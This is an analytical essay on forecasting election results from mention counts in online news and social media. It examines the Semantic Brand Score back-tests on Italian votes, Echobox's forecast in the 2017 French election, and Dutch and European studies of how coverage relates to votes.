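Fronzetti Colladon leaves open whether online news reveals election results or influences them. Parties that do well in the polls may attract more coverage, or readers who often see a politician's name may remember it and think of that politician more. Yasseri and Bright expect outlets to adjust their coverage to how important they think each party is. That judgement can be out of date, because it also depends on the party's seats in parliament and its last result. In the newspapers that Yasseri and Bright searched, parties with more coverage won more votes, but coverage had almost no relation to a party's gains or losses since the previous election. Those changes are the hard part to forecast, since a forecaster can look up the last result without counting any articles.

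The assumption that every mention helps a candidate is the easiest to doubt. *Twitter-based analysis of the dynamics of collective attention to political parties* (2015) lists support, disappointment and sarcasm among the reasons people post about a party. *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016) compared posts about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with the national polls. Counting attention to the two candidates did not show which had more support, but the trend in users' expressed opinions matched the polls and led them by about ten days. Opinion is harder to measure in news articles, because many report on a candidate without taking a side.

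A weaker version of the premise is that even bad coverage reflects a candidate's strength. Journalists put the most effort into investigating people who might win, and few editors would print a long series about the payroll of a candidate with 1 per cent support. This is a good reason to expect scandals to involve major candidates, but not to expect a candidate's share of mentions to match their support once a scandal is in the news, when mentions may be rising and support falling.

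The other distortions vary in size. In *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017) calculated that forecasting the 2013 German election from Twitter mentions of the leading candidates would have overestimated Chancellor Angela Merkel's party, the CDU, by roughly 40 points and underestimated the Social Democrats, led by her challenger Peer Steinbrück, by roughly 10. In terms of the formula, Merkel was about three and a half times as newsworthy as Steinbrück. She was both the head of government and the best-known politician in the race, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gap came from office and how much from fame. Media ownership can have a similar effect. Fronzetti Colladon's method overestimated Silvio Berlusconi's party, so he suggests adjusting the forecast when a candidate is a media tycoon.

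Office and fame last for years, so a forecaster might estimate their effect from earlier elections. Yasseri and Bright recommend correcting news counts for incumbency, but the direction of the correction isn't obvious. In their estimates, governing parties with a small share of the news won fewer votes than other parties with the same share, while governing parties with a large share won more. A scandal is harder to correct for, because the forecaster has to guess its effect while it is still unfolding.

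Calibration depends on the last premise, that the relation between attention and support carries over to the next election. It can correct a regular pattern, such as large parties getting more mentions per supporter, but not an advantage specific to one person or event. Jungherr and colleagues add that the relation may depend on the country and the period. In some places the parties that dominate online also dominate the vote, but in others, such as Germany in 2013, they don't. Echobox could not calibrate in 2017 because neither its data nor its method had existed at earlier elections.

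### Why mentions and votes might correlate

If mention shares closely matched vote shares in many past elections, the match could have arisen in at least three ways. How useful the counts are for forecasting the next election depends on which it was.

Journalists may have based their coverage on the polls. If editors send more reporters to Reed's rallies because Reed is ahead, Reed's mention share becomes a delayed and noisier copy of the poll average. A forecaster with good recent polls should then ignore the counts, because they add no information. During a polling embargo, the counts would mostly reflect the last polls before it, unless journalists also learn about the race in other ways, such as from party officials or crowd sizes.

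Fronzetti Colladon's forecasts were most accurate in the week when Italy's poll embargo began. One explanation he suggests but does not test is that journalists rely less on poll results at that point. If so, the articles contained information that the published polls did not. But his forecasts got worse the following week, when the embargo was still in force, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

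If coverage moves voters, mention counts could be more useful than polls because they would change first. But a forecaster would also need to know how long coverage takes to affect voters and whether it attracts them or puts them off, which mention share does not show. A later section covers researchers' estimates of whether coverage or support changes first.

Events may also move coverage and support at the same time. A strong performance in a televised debate brings a candidate more articles and more supporters, while a scandal brings more articles and fewer supporters. Neither coverage nor support then causes the other, and the correlation between them depends on what happens during the campaign. Mentions could closely match votes in ten elections decided by debates and rallies, then fail to match them in an eleventh when a scandal breaks.

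### François Fillon in 2017

The 2017 French presidential election had both kinds of event. François Fillon unexpectedly won the centre-right primary in November 2016, as Palgrave's *Anticipating Emmanuel Macron's Presidential Victory* recounts, and he entered the new year as the favourite. In January the satirical weekly Le Canard enchaîné alleged that members of his family, including his wife Penelope, had held fictitious jobs. Euronews' *Will the media decide France's next president* (2017) attributed the scale of the coverage to the nature of the story, which people with no interest in politics could follow and which raised the weekly's circulation. According to Antheaume (2017), nine of the ten most-read articles on Le Monde's website at one point were about the affair.

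Fillon's support fell while attention to him rose. Bouachrine and Adam (2021), in *Modelling the Impact of Scandals*, compared the polls with searches for the candidates in Google's news category. Fillon dominated the searches in the early months of the year, with several spikes that they attribute to the scandal, and his poll ratings dropped. Two weeks after the Euronews article, Atlantico's *Popularité* (2017) reported that 52 per cent of people had a favourable opinion of the centrist Emmanuel Macron, twice Fillon's figure. If journalists and readers had followed the polls, attention to Fillon would have shrunk.

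Further bursts of attention seem to have done him little more harm. Bouachrine and Adam conclude that most voters who were willing to abandon him did so when the story broke. They built this into a computer simulation in which each voter drops a candidate once the scandals pass a personal limit, then moves to the nearest acceptable rival or abstains. A mention share, by contrast, rises as much with the five-hundredth article about the affair as with the first. The evidence is modest because it rests on a visual comparison of curves in a student's internship report, and Google searches measure readers' interest rather than news output.

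Echobox's forecast is a more direct test, because the company published it before the vote and knew about the problem. Every hour it recorded the clicks on each of tens of thousands of French articles about the candidates, then compared the median traffic for each candidate. This measures audience attention rather than mention share. According to Echobox's *Marine Le Pen will probably not be the next French President* (2017), Fillon had led 39.5 per cent of the time since January, Mélenchon 24.8, Macron 22.0 and Le Pen 9.6. Echobox said that it was measuring interest, not support, and that Fillon's scores tended to be high during scandals involving his campaign.

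Echobox filtered out the spikes in negative attention to correct for the scandals, and the corrected data put Macron first and Fillon narrowly ahead of Le Pen. Macron finished first, but Le Pen came second and Fillon missed the run-off by just over a point. In its review of the forecast, Echobox wrote that it had not fully removed the distortion from the scandals. Reversing two candidates who finished so close together is not a large error, but polls did better. Vukovic and Lahdelma (2017), in *New election prediction*, found that the poll average was within one point of the result for every candidate.

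Even if Echobox had found the right correction for Fillon, it might not have worked for other candidates. On 2 March the European Parliament lifted Le Pen's immunity from prosecution over pictures of Islamic State violence that she had posted on Twitter. Echobox's data showed little change in attention to her, because Macron's policy announcement dominated the news that day. A standard discount for scandal would have been unnecessary for Le Pen and too small for Fillon, whose legal trouble made him much more newsworthy.

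By contrast, attention to Mélenchon and his support in the polls both rose after the first televised debate on 20 March. His case alone would suggest that attention is a good proxy for support, while Fillon's would suggest that it is a very poor one. The simplest explanation is that events moved both attention and support, in the same direction for Mélenchon and in opposite directions for Fillon.

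Bouachrine and Adam suggest that coverage and support affected each other. They think the scandal coverage lowered Fillon's support, while Le Pen's strong polls brought her more coverage, which then lost her votes. The effect of the coverage on Fillon is hard to separate from that of the event itself, because voters knew about the jobs only from the press. The claim about Le Pen is more speculative, since many other things happened in the same weeks.

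Echobox probably increased its error by measuring attention over the whole campaign, including the weeks when the scandal was at its height. A count from the last week or two before the vote would have included less of that coverage, and by then, according to Vukovic and Lahdelma, Fillon's support had stabilised.

Before the run-off, Echobox argued that Fillon's campaign was unique and that the company would not make the same mistake with Macron and Le Pen. That was reasonable for two candidates it had been watching since January, with the vote only days away. The argument is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the method in other countries and years, because corruption stories about leading candidates are not rare.

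### Attention to politics is not support

The most general form of the objection comes from Jungherr and colleagues, who argue that digital traces, the records people leave when they use online services, measure attention to politics rather than support for politicians. Someone answering a pollster reports a preference, but someone posting about a party may be reacting to a debate, an article or somebody else's joke, so the post shows only that the party had their attention at that moment. Support for parties also changes slowly, while attention jumps from day to day.

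Their criticism of earlier studies concerns validity, or whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. Those studies checked that Twitter counts correlated with polls or results, which is called convergent validity. They did not test discriminant validity by checking whether the counts correlated even better with something else, such as the amount of news about each party. Without that test, a researcher who finds a match in one election can't tell whether the counts measure support or attention that happened to go to the popular parties. Most of the studies were also back-tests, run on elections that were already over. Gayo-Avello (2013), an earlier review of the whole field, concluded that the predictive power of Twitter was somewhat exaggerated but saw some reasons for optimism.

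Jungherr and colleagues tested their view on tweets from the twelve weeks before the German election of September 2013. They counted mentions of eight parties and compared each party's share with its result. The mean absolute error was 7.4 points when they counted the parties' names and 9.7 when they counted hashtags. Counting only positive tweets raised the error to between 13 and 17 points, depending on how they identified those tweets. The share of users who mentioned each party was off by 19 to 21 points, partly because many users named several parties, so the shares added up to far more than 100 percent. A forecast from polls taken three weeks or more before the vote was off by 1.1 points, and repeating the result of the previous election would have been off by 3.6.

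The errors were largest for parties that attracted attention for reasons other than popularity. The Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet policy and had many supporters online, got 14 per cent of the mentions by name and 2.2 per cent of the vote. The liberal FDP got nearly 17 per cent of the mentions and 4.8 per cent of the vote. Jungherr and colleagues think the FDP was probably mentioned so often because it had failed to enter the Bavarian parliament a week before the federal election, which led to speculation that it would fail again.

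Jungherr and colleagues also found no systematic correlation between the daily mention shares and the polls. The FDP's poll rating typically varied by about 0.6 points around its average during the campaign, while its mention share varied by about 4. Mentions of the two largest parties jumped on the day of the televised debate between their leaders. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the errors in the final forecast, because the polls hardly moved in what they describe as an uneventful campaign, so there was little movement for the mentions to match. They also caution that their findings come from one election in a country where few people used Twitter.

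Their argument also applies to news coverage, but the errors are probably a different size because journalists decide what appears on a news site. Editors still have reasons to give a party more space than its support deserves, and a party that may lose all its seats is as attractive a story to them as it was to German Twitter users. News counts measure journalists' attention, which may be steadier than the public's but still differs from voters' support.

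Someone who uses mention shares can reply that a forecast only needs a relation between mention shares and results that holds from one election to the next, whether or not it is causal. Answering a pollster doesn't cause anyone to vote, and forecasters use polls because the answers have matched the results often enough. If mention shares had come within 3 points of the result in 30 elections, it would be odd to reject them because journalists and voters have different motives.

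The reply is correct, but polls have a record of hundreds of elections, and it is easy to see why they work, since pollsters ask people how they will vote. Forecasters have tested mention shares in online news in only a handful of votes. With so few tests, confidence that the relation will hold next time has to rest mainly on an explanation of why it held before, which is what Jungherr and colleagues ask for. The most likely explanation is that journalists follow the polls, in which case the relation would be fairly stable but the counts would add almost nothing for anyone who has good polls. The counts would add something if coverage moves voters, or if events move both coverage and voters, but the relation would then be more likely to break.

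Forecasters can learn something from the counts without settling whether attention reflects support. They can publish the mention-share forecast next to the last election result and the latest polls, and note any candidate who is in the news for reasons unrelated to popularity. If all three agree, the counts have added little. If they disagree and no obvious scandal, celebrity or office explains the gap, the difference may be real information about the race. To find out how often such differences are informative, forecasters have to record them over several elections and compare them with the results.

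## Back-tests on four Italian votes

Much of the direct evidence on online news comes from Fronzetti Colladon's four back-tests. Two cover the 2016 election for mayor of Rome. Virginia Raggi of the anti-establishment Five Star Movement came first on 5 June and beat Roberto Giachetti of the centre-left Democratic Party in the run-off on 19 June. The third covers the referendum of 4 December 2016, in which 59.1 per cent of voters rejected a reform of parliament and of the regions' powers. Prime Minister Matteo Renzi, who had campaigned for the reform, resigned. The fourth covers the general election of 4 March 2018, for which he used the lower-house votes.

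He collected 17,678 articles on the referendum, 11,214 on the general election, 4,370 on the first round in Rome and 1,422 on the run-off. The articles came from Event Registry, although *IJF*, the GDELT Project's blog post about the study, lists it as a use of GDELT's data. Anyone who repeats the forecasts with GDELT will therefore have a different mix of sites.

### The Semantic Brand Score

His forecasts use the Semantic Brand Score (SBS) instead of a plain count. He introduced the score two years earlier, in *The Semantic Brand Score* (2018), to measure a brand's importance in a body of text. The election study treats a politician's name as a brand. The score adds up three measures: prevalence, diversity and connectivity.

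Prevalence is how often the name occurs. The other two come from a network of words. Software takes the first 30 per cent of each article, deletes punctuation and very common words such as "the", and reduces the remaining words to their stems, so that "vote" and "voting" become the same word. It then links any two words that occur within seven words of each other and weights each link by how many times this happens. Fronzetti Colladon removed every link with a weight of 1, because words that occur together only once probably do so by chance.

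Diversity is the number of different words linked to the name. If reporters mention a candidate 500 times, but always next to "court" and "fraud", the candidate has high prevalence and low diversity.

Connectivity is how often the name lies on the shortest path between two other words. The length of a link is 1 divided by its weight, so words that often occur together are close. If "tram" and "school" occur near each other only twice, the direct link between them is 1/2 long. If each of them occurs 20 times near "Marsh", the route through Marsh is 1/20 + 1/20, or 1/10, long. The shortest path between the two words therefore runs through Marsh, which raises Marsh's score. The software repeats this for every pair of words in the network. A name scores highly if it connects subjects that journalists otherwise write about separately. The original version of the score ignored link weights when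 finding shortest paths, but the version in the election study uses them.

The three measures have different units, so he standardised each one by subtracting its mean across the words in the articles and dividing by its standard deviation. *Decoding excellence*, a later study of job advertisements, writes the formula (*Decoding excellence*, 2024) with PR for prevalence, DI for diversity and CO for connectivity:

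SBS = (PR − mean PR) / sd PR + (DI − mean DI) / sd DI + (CO − mean CO) / sd CO

As with mention shares, an option's forecast is its score divided by the sum of all the options' scores.

Standardising has two side effects. The standard deviations set the relative weights of the three measures and are calculated from the articles, so the weights change from one vote to the next. Subtracting the mean lowers a rarely mentioned name's score by a larger proportion than a common one's. If the average word occurs 10 times, one party 1,000 times and another 50 times, the small party has 4.8 per cent of the raw mentions but only 3.9 per cent after the subtraction. A party whose name was rarer than the average word would get a negative prevalence score.

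### The Rome run-off, step by step

With only two candidates, the run-off is the easiest of the four forecasts to follow. These are the standardised scores for the period between the two rounds:

| Measure | Raggi | Giachetti | Raggi's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 28.74 | 15.90 | 64.38 |
| Diversity | 14.87 | 10.30 | 59.09 |
| Connectivity | 16.03 | 3.76 | 80.99 |
| Full score | 59.64 | 29.95 | 66.57 |

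The forecast for Raggi is 59.64 / (59.64 + 29.95), or 66.57 per cent. She won 67.15 per cent, so the forecast was 0.58 points too low. Frequency alone would have given 64.38 per cent, which is 2.77 points too low.

The full score did better than each of its parts because their errors cancelled. Its forecast is a weighted average of the three parts' forecasts. In the run-off, prevalence had about half the weight, diversity 28 per cent and connectivity 22 per cent. Diversity was 8 points too low for Raggi and connectivity 14 points too high. In the referendum, one week before the vote, diversity put Yes 8 points too high, connectivity put it 10 points too low, and the full score was off by 1.6 points.

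It may not be just luck that the errors offset each other. In both votes, diversity understated the gap between the two options and connectivity overstated it, and there is a plausible reason for each. A name that occurs twice as often doesn't appear near twice as many different words, because many of its neighbours repeat, whereas the most prominent name in a network tends to lie on a very large share of the shortest paths. But how well the errors offset each other depends on the weights that the standardisation produces, and two votes are too few to show that the errors will usually cancel.

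The polls in this comparison were also weak. The last polls gave Raggi 56.89 per cent, but pollsters had taken them about two weeks before the first round, when a run-off between her and Giachetti was still hypothetical. The articles date from 6 to 18 June, so journalists already knew that she had led the first round by 10 points. They run up to the day before the vote, which gave this forecast a lead time of one day, not the week that Fronzetti Colladon recommends.

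The first round is a fairer baseline. Raggi won 35.26 per cent and Giachetti 24.91, so she had 58.6 per cent of the votes cast for the two of them. Using that share as the forecast would have missed the runoff result by 8.5 points, a far larger error than that of the forecast from news articles. Of the four news-based forecasts, this one adds the most to what a forecaster would already have known.

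### One week before the vote

For the other three votes, he computed a separate forecast from each week's articles, and the best ones came from the week that ended seven days before the vote. The table compares these forecasts, and the one for the run-off, with the last polls. For votes with more than two options, it gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points.

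| Vote | Result | Full score | Frequency alone | Last polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum, Yes (%) | 40.90 | 42.50 | 45.21 | 47.35 |
| Rome run-off, Raggi (%) | 67.15 | 66.57 | 64.38 | 56.89 |
| Rome first round, MAPE (%) | | 14.75 | 19.03 | 21.95 |
| Rome first round, MAE | | 3.00 | 4.29 | 4.05 |
| General election, MAPE (%) | | 19.76 | 24.71 | 25.63 |
| General election, MAE | | 3.97 | 4.35 | 3.36 |

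The referendum is the clearest success. The polls and the articles both pointed to a No, but the polls overestimated Yes by 6.45 points. "No" scored higher than "Yes" in all nine weeks. Two weeks before the vote, in the last week with published polls, the score put Yes at 43.9 per cent, already closer to the result than the polls were.

In the first round in Rome, the forecast ranked the four main candidates correctly. It gave Raggi 35.2 per cent of the votes cast for the four (actual share 38.4), Giachetti 29.7 (27.1), the right's candidate Giorgia Meloni 19.7 (22.5), and the independent Alfio Marchini 15.4 (12.0). No error was larger than 3.5 points, but the forecast halved Raggi's lead over Giachetti.

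In the general election, the score's forecasts had a lower MAPE than the polls but a higher MAE. MAPE divides each error by the party's actual vote share, so an error of a given size counts for more on a small party. The score was off by only 0.08 and 0.13 points on the two smallest parties, and its large errors were on two of the bigger ones.

*Brand Intelligence Analytics for the 2020 US Democratic Presidential Primaries* (Grippa and Fronzetti Colladon, 2021) overstates the record in claiming that the method had "lower errors than polls in four electoral events". The claim holds for three of the events, and for the fourth by only one of the two measures. With frequency alone, the study's closest equivalent to a mention share, it holds for two. The frequency forecast had a larger MAE than the last polls in both the first round and the general election.

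Italy's polling embargo also made the polls older than the articles. The last polls appeared 16 to 20 days before the vote, while the articles in the best week date from 7 to 13 days before it. Fronzetti Colladon acknowledges that the comparison would be fairer without the embargo, and that he did not set out to prove his forecasts better than polls.

### The other weeks

His forecasts from other weeks were much worse, as the MAPE for each week shows. Week 0 is the week of the vote, up to the day before. A dash means there was no figure for that week.

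| Weeks before | Rome, full score | Rome, frequency | Rome, polls | General, full score | General, frequency | General, polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.1 | 47.6 | 8.8 | – | – | – |
| 7 | 54.1 | 48.5 | – | 66.1 | 69.2 | 29.5 |
| 6 | 55.5 | 52.8 | 10.5 | 23.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 116.7 | 100.1 | 13.9 | 35.3 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 26.3 | 22.2 | 22.0 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 23.9 | 32.0 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
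| 2 | 32.2 | 34.0 | 22.0 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 19.0 | – | 19.8 | 24.7 | – |
| 0 | 33.8 | 34.9 | – | 26.4 | 23.9 | – |

Predicting 25 per cent for each of the four candidates in Rome would have given a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 40.7. The full score had a higher MAPE in each of the first six weeks. Five weeks before the vote, its forecasts were off by an average of 20.1 percentage points, while the candidates' shares averaged 25 per cent.

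In weeks with both polls and articles, the polls were usually more accurate than the forecasts from news attention. They had the smaller error in all six such weeks in Rome and in four of the six before the general election (five by MAE). In the referendum, the news-based forecast had the smaller error, at least in the last week with polls.

Rome's last polls were also easy to beat. The polls published eight, six and five weeks before the first round were more accurate, and all three beat the score's best week. Nobody in May 2016 could have known that the older polls were better, but the last polls' MAPE of 21.95 reflects a bad period for the pollsters as well as the age of their polls.

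Fronzetti Colladon identified the best week in hindsight, by comparing each week's forecast with the result, which is a general problem with back-tests. In Rome, picking the next week would have given a MAPE of 33.8 instead of 14.8. But the same week was best in all three votes for which he made weekly forecasts, so someone who learned the rule from the two 2016 votes and applied it in 2018 would have used the week with the lowest MAPE.

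This is weak evidence for the rule. Articles from near the vote should be more informative than those from two months earlier, so the best week is likely to be one of the last few. If each of the last three weeks were equally likely to be best, the same week would be best in all three votes one time in nine. The rule also depends on the measure. By MAE, the best week for forecasting the general election was the sixth before the vote, with an error of 2.50 points against 3.97 for the week the rule picks. For frequency alone, the sixth week was best by both measures.

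He offers several possible reasons for the one-week lead and says he has tested none of them. One is the poll ban's effect on journalists. Another is that articles take time to spread and appear in search engines, so those from the second-to-last week may reach more voters. Search engines usually list news within hours, though, so a week's delay seems long. This explanation also assumes that coverage changes votes, which the study leaves open.

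The weekly figures also make it harder to say what the full score adds to a count of names. Across the two elections, frequency alone had the lower MAPE in 11 of the 17 weeks. The full score did better mostly near the vote, in five of the six last weeks, by a clear margin in the best week and by about two points or less in the others. This mildly supports using the full score for a forecast a week before polling day, but over a two-month campaign, counting names would have worked slightly better and needed no network.

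### Choosing names and words

He also chose settings other than the best week after seeing the results. He adds the three standardised measures, as in his earlier work, and reports that alternatives such as their geometric mean gave worse forecasts. He rejected daily periods and party names for the same reason. None of these choices is odd, and research on politicians as brands gives some independent reason to prefer leaders' names. But a forecaster in February 2018 could have argued equally well for party names and published a much less accurate forecast.

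The referendum forecast also depends on which words count for which side. Fronzetti Colladon based it only on the words "Yes" and "No", but he also computed a score for Renzi, the best-known campaigner for Yes. For most of the nine weeks, Renzi's name scored higher than either word. If he had added Renzi's score to that of Yes, as he combined Beppe Grillo with Luigi Di Maio to represent the Five Star Movement, the forecast in those weeks would have been a victory for Yes. There are good reasons not to do this, since Renzi was prime minister and in the news for other things, and many people voted No to get rid of him. But those reasons depend on what the coverage meant to voters, which a count doesn't measure.

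Any ordinary uses of "no" that were counted as mentions of the ballot option would also have made the forecast look more accurate than it was. If a tenth of the word's score came from such uses, removing them would raise the forecast for Yes from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent and the error from 1.6 to 4.2 points. Ordinary uses of the Italian word for "yes" would have the opposite effect. The net effect could be close to zero, but finding out would require sorting a sample of a few hundred sentences by hand.

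### Berlusconi and the Five Star Movement

The largest error was on Forza Italia, the centre-right party of the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi. The table compares the forecast for the general election with the results, which Fronzetti Colladon rescaled so that the six parties add up to 100.

| Party | Name or names measured | Forecast (%) | Result (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Star Movement | Di Maio, Grillo | 26.26 | 36.09 | −9.83 |
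| Democratic Party | Renzi | 19.74 | 20.69 | −0.95 |
| Lega | Salvini | 18.13 | 19.19 | −1.06 |
| Forza Italia | Berlusconi | 27.26 | 15.48 | +11.78 |
| Brothers of Italy | Meloni | 4.73 | 4.81 | −0.08 |
| Free and Equal | Grasso | 3.87 | 3.75 | +0.12 |

The forecast put Forza Italia first, but it came fourth. The forecasts for four of the six parties were within about a point, a good result for a method that uses no polling, and the other two were off by about ten points. These errors would have mattered in practice, because the forecast gave the alliance of Forza Italia, the Lega and Brothers of Italy 50.1 per cent of the six-party vote, and it won 39.5 per cent.

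Fronzetti Colladon suspects that Berlusconi got more coverage because his companies control television channels, newspapers and magazines, and therefore proposes an adjustment for media tycoons. Fame is another possible explanation, since Berlusconi had been at the centre of Italian politics for more than two decades and papers he did not own also found him newsworthy. A forecaster could test whether ownership was the reason by recalculating the shares without the sites linked to his companies. If his share stayed at 27 per cent, ownership would not explain the extra coverage.

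Correcting for Berlusconi would have removed only part of the forecast's error. If the forecaster had known Forza Italia's exact share and divided the rest among the other five parties in proportion to their scores, the average error would have fallen from 4.0 points to 1.9. The Five Star Movement's forecast would have risen to 30.5 per cent, still 5.6 points too low, and the Democratic Party and the Lega would each have been about 2 points too high. So the movement's leaders were less newsworthy than its vote share would suggest, even though the forecast counted two names for it and one for each other party. The study's only explanation for this is Berlusconi's greater exposure.

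An adjustment for the next election would also have to be based on this one case. Berlusconi's share of the scores was about 1.8 times his party's share of the vote, but the ratio could be very different for another tycoon in another country, or for Berlusconi himself a year later.

Fronzetti Colladon also notes that he measured only online news, in one language and one country, and that false stories could distort the scores. He recommends combining the score with a measure of tone, which he did not do. Measuring tone might have distinguished interest in Berlusconi from support for him.

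### Later uses of the score

In *Brand Intelligence Analytics*, Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa (2020) later applied the score to the 2020 Democratic primaries in the United States. They collected 50,000 American articles from 10 to 25 November 2019 and scored the four candidates who averaged more than 5 per cent in national polls. They compared the scores with the polls because the first votes were more than two months away.

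| Candidate | Polls, rescaled (%) | Share of scores (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 36.0 | 40.0 | +4.0 |
| Warren | 29.3 | 23.1 | −6.2 |
| Sanders | 24.0 | 20.6 | −3.4 |
| Buttigieg | 10.7 | 16.3 | +5.6 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the average difference is 4.8 points. Joe Biden's share may have been too high because much of the attention to him had little to do with his campaign but counted toward his score like any other. The most frequent words near his name included "Burisma", "Hunter", "investigation" and "son", from the affair over his son's job with a Ukrainian gas company, which was part of the impeachment inquiry into Donald Trump.

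Pete Buttigieg is the more interesting case, because the news ranked him well above his polls and he did well when voting began. He won 24 per cent in New Hampshire in February, close behind Bernie Sanders's 26. This fits the idea that coverage rises before support does, but it is weak evidence, because it compares one candidate's result in one small state with national polls taken three months earlier.

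In *Brand Network Booster*, Cancellieri, Didimo and colleagues (2023) studied the same primaries with software that recommends which words a campaign should link to a candidate's name. They used 508 articles from 25 February to 2 March, the week before Super Tuesday (3 March), the day when the most states vote. They did not forecast vote shares, but they cite the Italian study for the claim that the week before a vote is the most informative. In all three Italian votes with weekly forecasts, forecasts from that week were less accurate than those from the week before it.

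A forecaster could borrow one improvement from their study. Before building the network, they used software to match each mention of a person to an entry in Wikidata, a public database of people and things, so that "Joe" counted for Biden only when it referred to him. This would help with ambiguous surnames in any count of names.

The score has changed since it was tested on the four Italian votes, and a forecaster who uses the newer options is no longer using the method tested on those votes. The app that Fronzetti Colladon and Grippa describe can replace the simple count of linked words with a version of diversity that rewards unusual ones. Each linked word adds log10((N − 1) / g), where N is the number of words in the network and g is the number of words that the linked word is connected to. In a network of 1,001 words, a link to a word with 10 connections adds 2 points, and a link to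 a word with 500 connections adds 0.3. *Forecasting consumer confidence through semantic network analysis of online news* (2021) applies the newer score to economic terms. The app also lets the user weight articles by the importance of the website, which the original study did not do, and choose between several ways of standardising.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a later election. Greco, Fronzetti Colladon and Polli (2020) applied the score to social media posts about Italy's government crisis of August 2019 to find which topics dominated the discussion. Cancellieri and colleagues list election forecasting among the score's proven uses, but they cite only the same 2020 study as evidence.

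Italy's European election of May 2019 would have been a good test of whether the discount for Berlusconi lasts from one election to the next. Between the 2018 and 2019 votes, the Lega rose from 17.4 to 34.3 per cent and Forza Italia fell from 14.0 to 8.8, according to Ipsos' *Elezioni europee 2019* (2019). Comin & Partners' *Europee 2019* (2019) reports on a study by three Italian universities that compared the result with the party leaders' presence in the media. The Lega's leader, Matteo Salvini, captured the attention of the press and television, though much of the coverage was critical, and his party came first by a wide margin. That fits the view that even hostile attention goes with support, but Salvini was also deputy prime minister at the time, and the study covers newspapers, television and social media rather than online news. The test would have required a count of online articles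 from the campaign, with the discount fixed in advance at its 2018 value.

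## Mention counts and results across many parties

The four votes Fronzetti Colladon studied all took place in Italy within two years, and one politician, Berlusconi, distorted one of the forecasts. Larger collections of results better show how closely coverage and votes are usually related, though most of them use data on newspapers, television or Google searches rather than online news.

### Newspapers and tweets in five Dutch elections

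Sanders and van den Bosch suspected that people who tweet about a party are mostly reacting to the news, not revealing how they will vote. To test this, they compared eleven parties' shares of tweets, newspaper articles and votes in the lower-house elections of 2012 and 2017 and in the 2011, 2015 and 2019 votes that decided the make-up of the Senate. Over the ten days before each vote, 58,842 newspaper articles and about 2.2 million tweets in all named at least one of the parties.

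The evidence for their suspicion was weak, because tweets matched the news only slightly better than they matched the results. It was clearer that newspapers came closer to the results than tweets did. They did so in four of the five elections, measured by either the correlation or the total error, which adds up the gaps for all eleven parties. Newspapers did better even though there were fewer than three articles for every hundred tweets, so the volume of data mattered less than who was writing.

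The exception was 2012, when two parties were competing for first place. Sanders and van den Bosch do not explain why the newspapers did worse that year. If supporters of smaller parties switched to one of the two leaders in the last days, a ten-day count would have understated both.

Newspapers consistently under-covered the PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-Islam party, relative to its vote. They consistently over-covered the Christian Democratic CDA and, to a lesser extent, the Social Democratic PvdA. Sanders and van den Bosch attribute the CDA's extra coverage to its past as the largest party for long periods of the twentieth century, and say newspapers still write about it as it declines. They also say that people have long been reluctant to admit voting for the PVV. That would explain why a poll underestimates the party, but not why journalists write less about it. The search terms may be part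 of the reason. They included the party's abbreviation but not Wilders's name, so articles that named only him were not counted.

A forecaster could use the newsworthiness formula to correct for a bias this consistent. But the data end in 2019, four years before the PVV came first in a national election, and coverage of a party may change a lot as it approaches power.

The test was also easier because it covered only the eleven parties that won seats in all five elections, and journalists know the size of established parties best. This left out Forum for Democracy, a new party that won the most votes in 2019.

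### What half of the coverage is worth in votes

Yasseri and Bright's data on European elections cover 59 party results from 2009 and 2014 in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Each party won more than 5 per cent of the vote in at least one of the two years. Across the 59 results, the correlation between newspaper mentions and vote share was 0.84.

They also estimated a calibration line of the kind described earlier. For an established party outside government, it is

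vote share = 3.66 + 0.66 × news share

A party with half of the coverage therefore has a forecast of 36.7 per cent of the vote, not 50. For governing parties, they estimated a correction of −6.24 to the intercept and +0.35 to the slope, which gives

vote share = −2.58 + 1.01 × news share

A governing party with half of the coverage has a forecast vote share of 47.9 per cent. With 10 per cent of the coverage, the forecast is 7.5 per cent for a governing party and 10.3 per cent for an established party outside government. The two forecasts are equal at about 18 per cent of the coverage. A plausible reason for the lower forecast for small governing parties is that a junior coalition partner's ministers keep it in the news even when it is losing voters.

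Suppose five established parties get 36, 30, 14, 12 and 8 per cent of the mentions, and only the first is in government. Their forecast vote shares are 33.8, 23.5, 12.9, 11.6 and 8.9 per cent, which add up to 90.7. The forecaster should not scale these up to 100 in this case, because Yasseri and Bright's vote shares are percentages of all votes and their data leave out most small parties. The missing 9 points are roughly what those parties would win.

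The line for governing parties is much less certain than the line for other parties. The correction to the slope has a standard error of 0.16, so the true correction could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.7. The correction to the intercept is not statistically different from zero. The data come from only ten national contests, each with few parties in government. A forecaster could reasonably use the slope of 0.66 for every party and treat the forecast for a governing party with a large share of the coverage as probably too low.

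### How a high correlation can hide large errors

Correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, whatever its slope. Mention shares used directly as forecasts are accurate only if the points lie close to one particular line, where 30 per cent of mentions means 30 per cent of votes. A correlation of 0.84 can therefore occur even when mention shares are poor forecasts of vote shares. In the following invented election, the correlation between mentions and votes is 0.99.

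| Party | Mention share (%) | Vote share (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 40 | +15 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| D | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| E | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The mean absolute error is 6 points, and the forecast gives party A an absolute majority that it does not have. Calibration would remove most of this error, because the exaggeration is regular. It would not remove the scatter of results around the line, which is

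typical error = s × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation and s is the standard deviation of the vote shares, a measure of how widely they vary. The fit statistics in Yasseri and Bright's published article imply that s was about 10.6 points. With a correlation of 0.84, the square root is 0.54, so the typical error is about 5.7 points. A party with a forecast of 37 per cent could easily win anything from 26 to 48.

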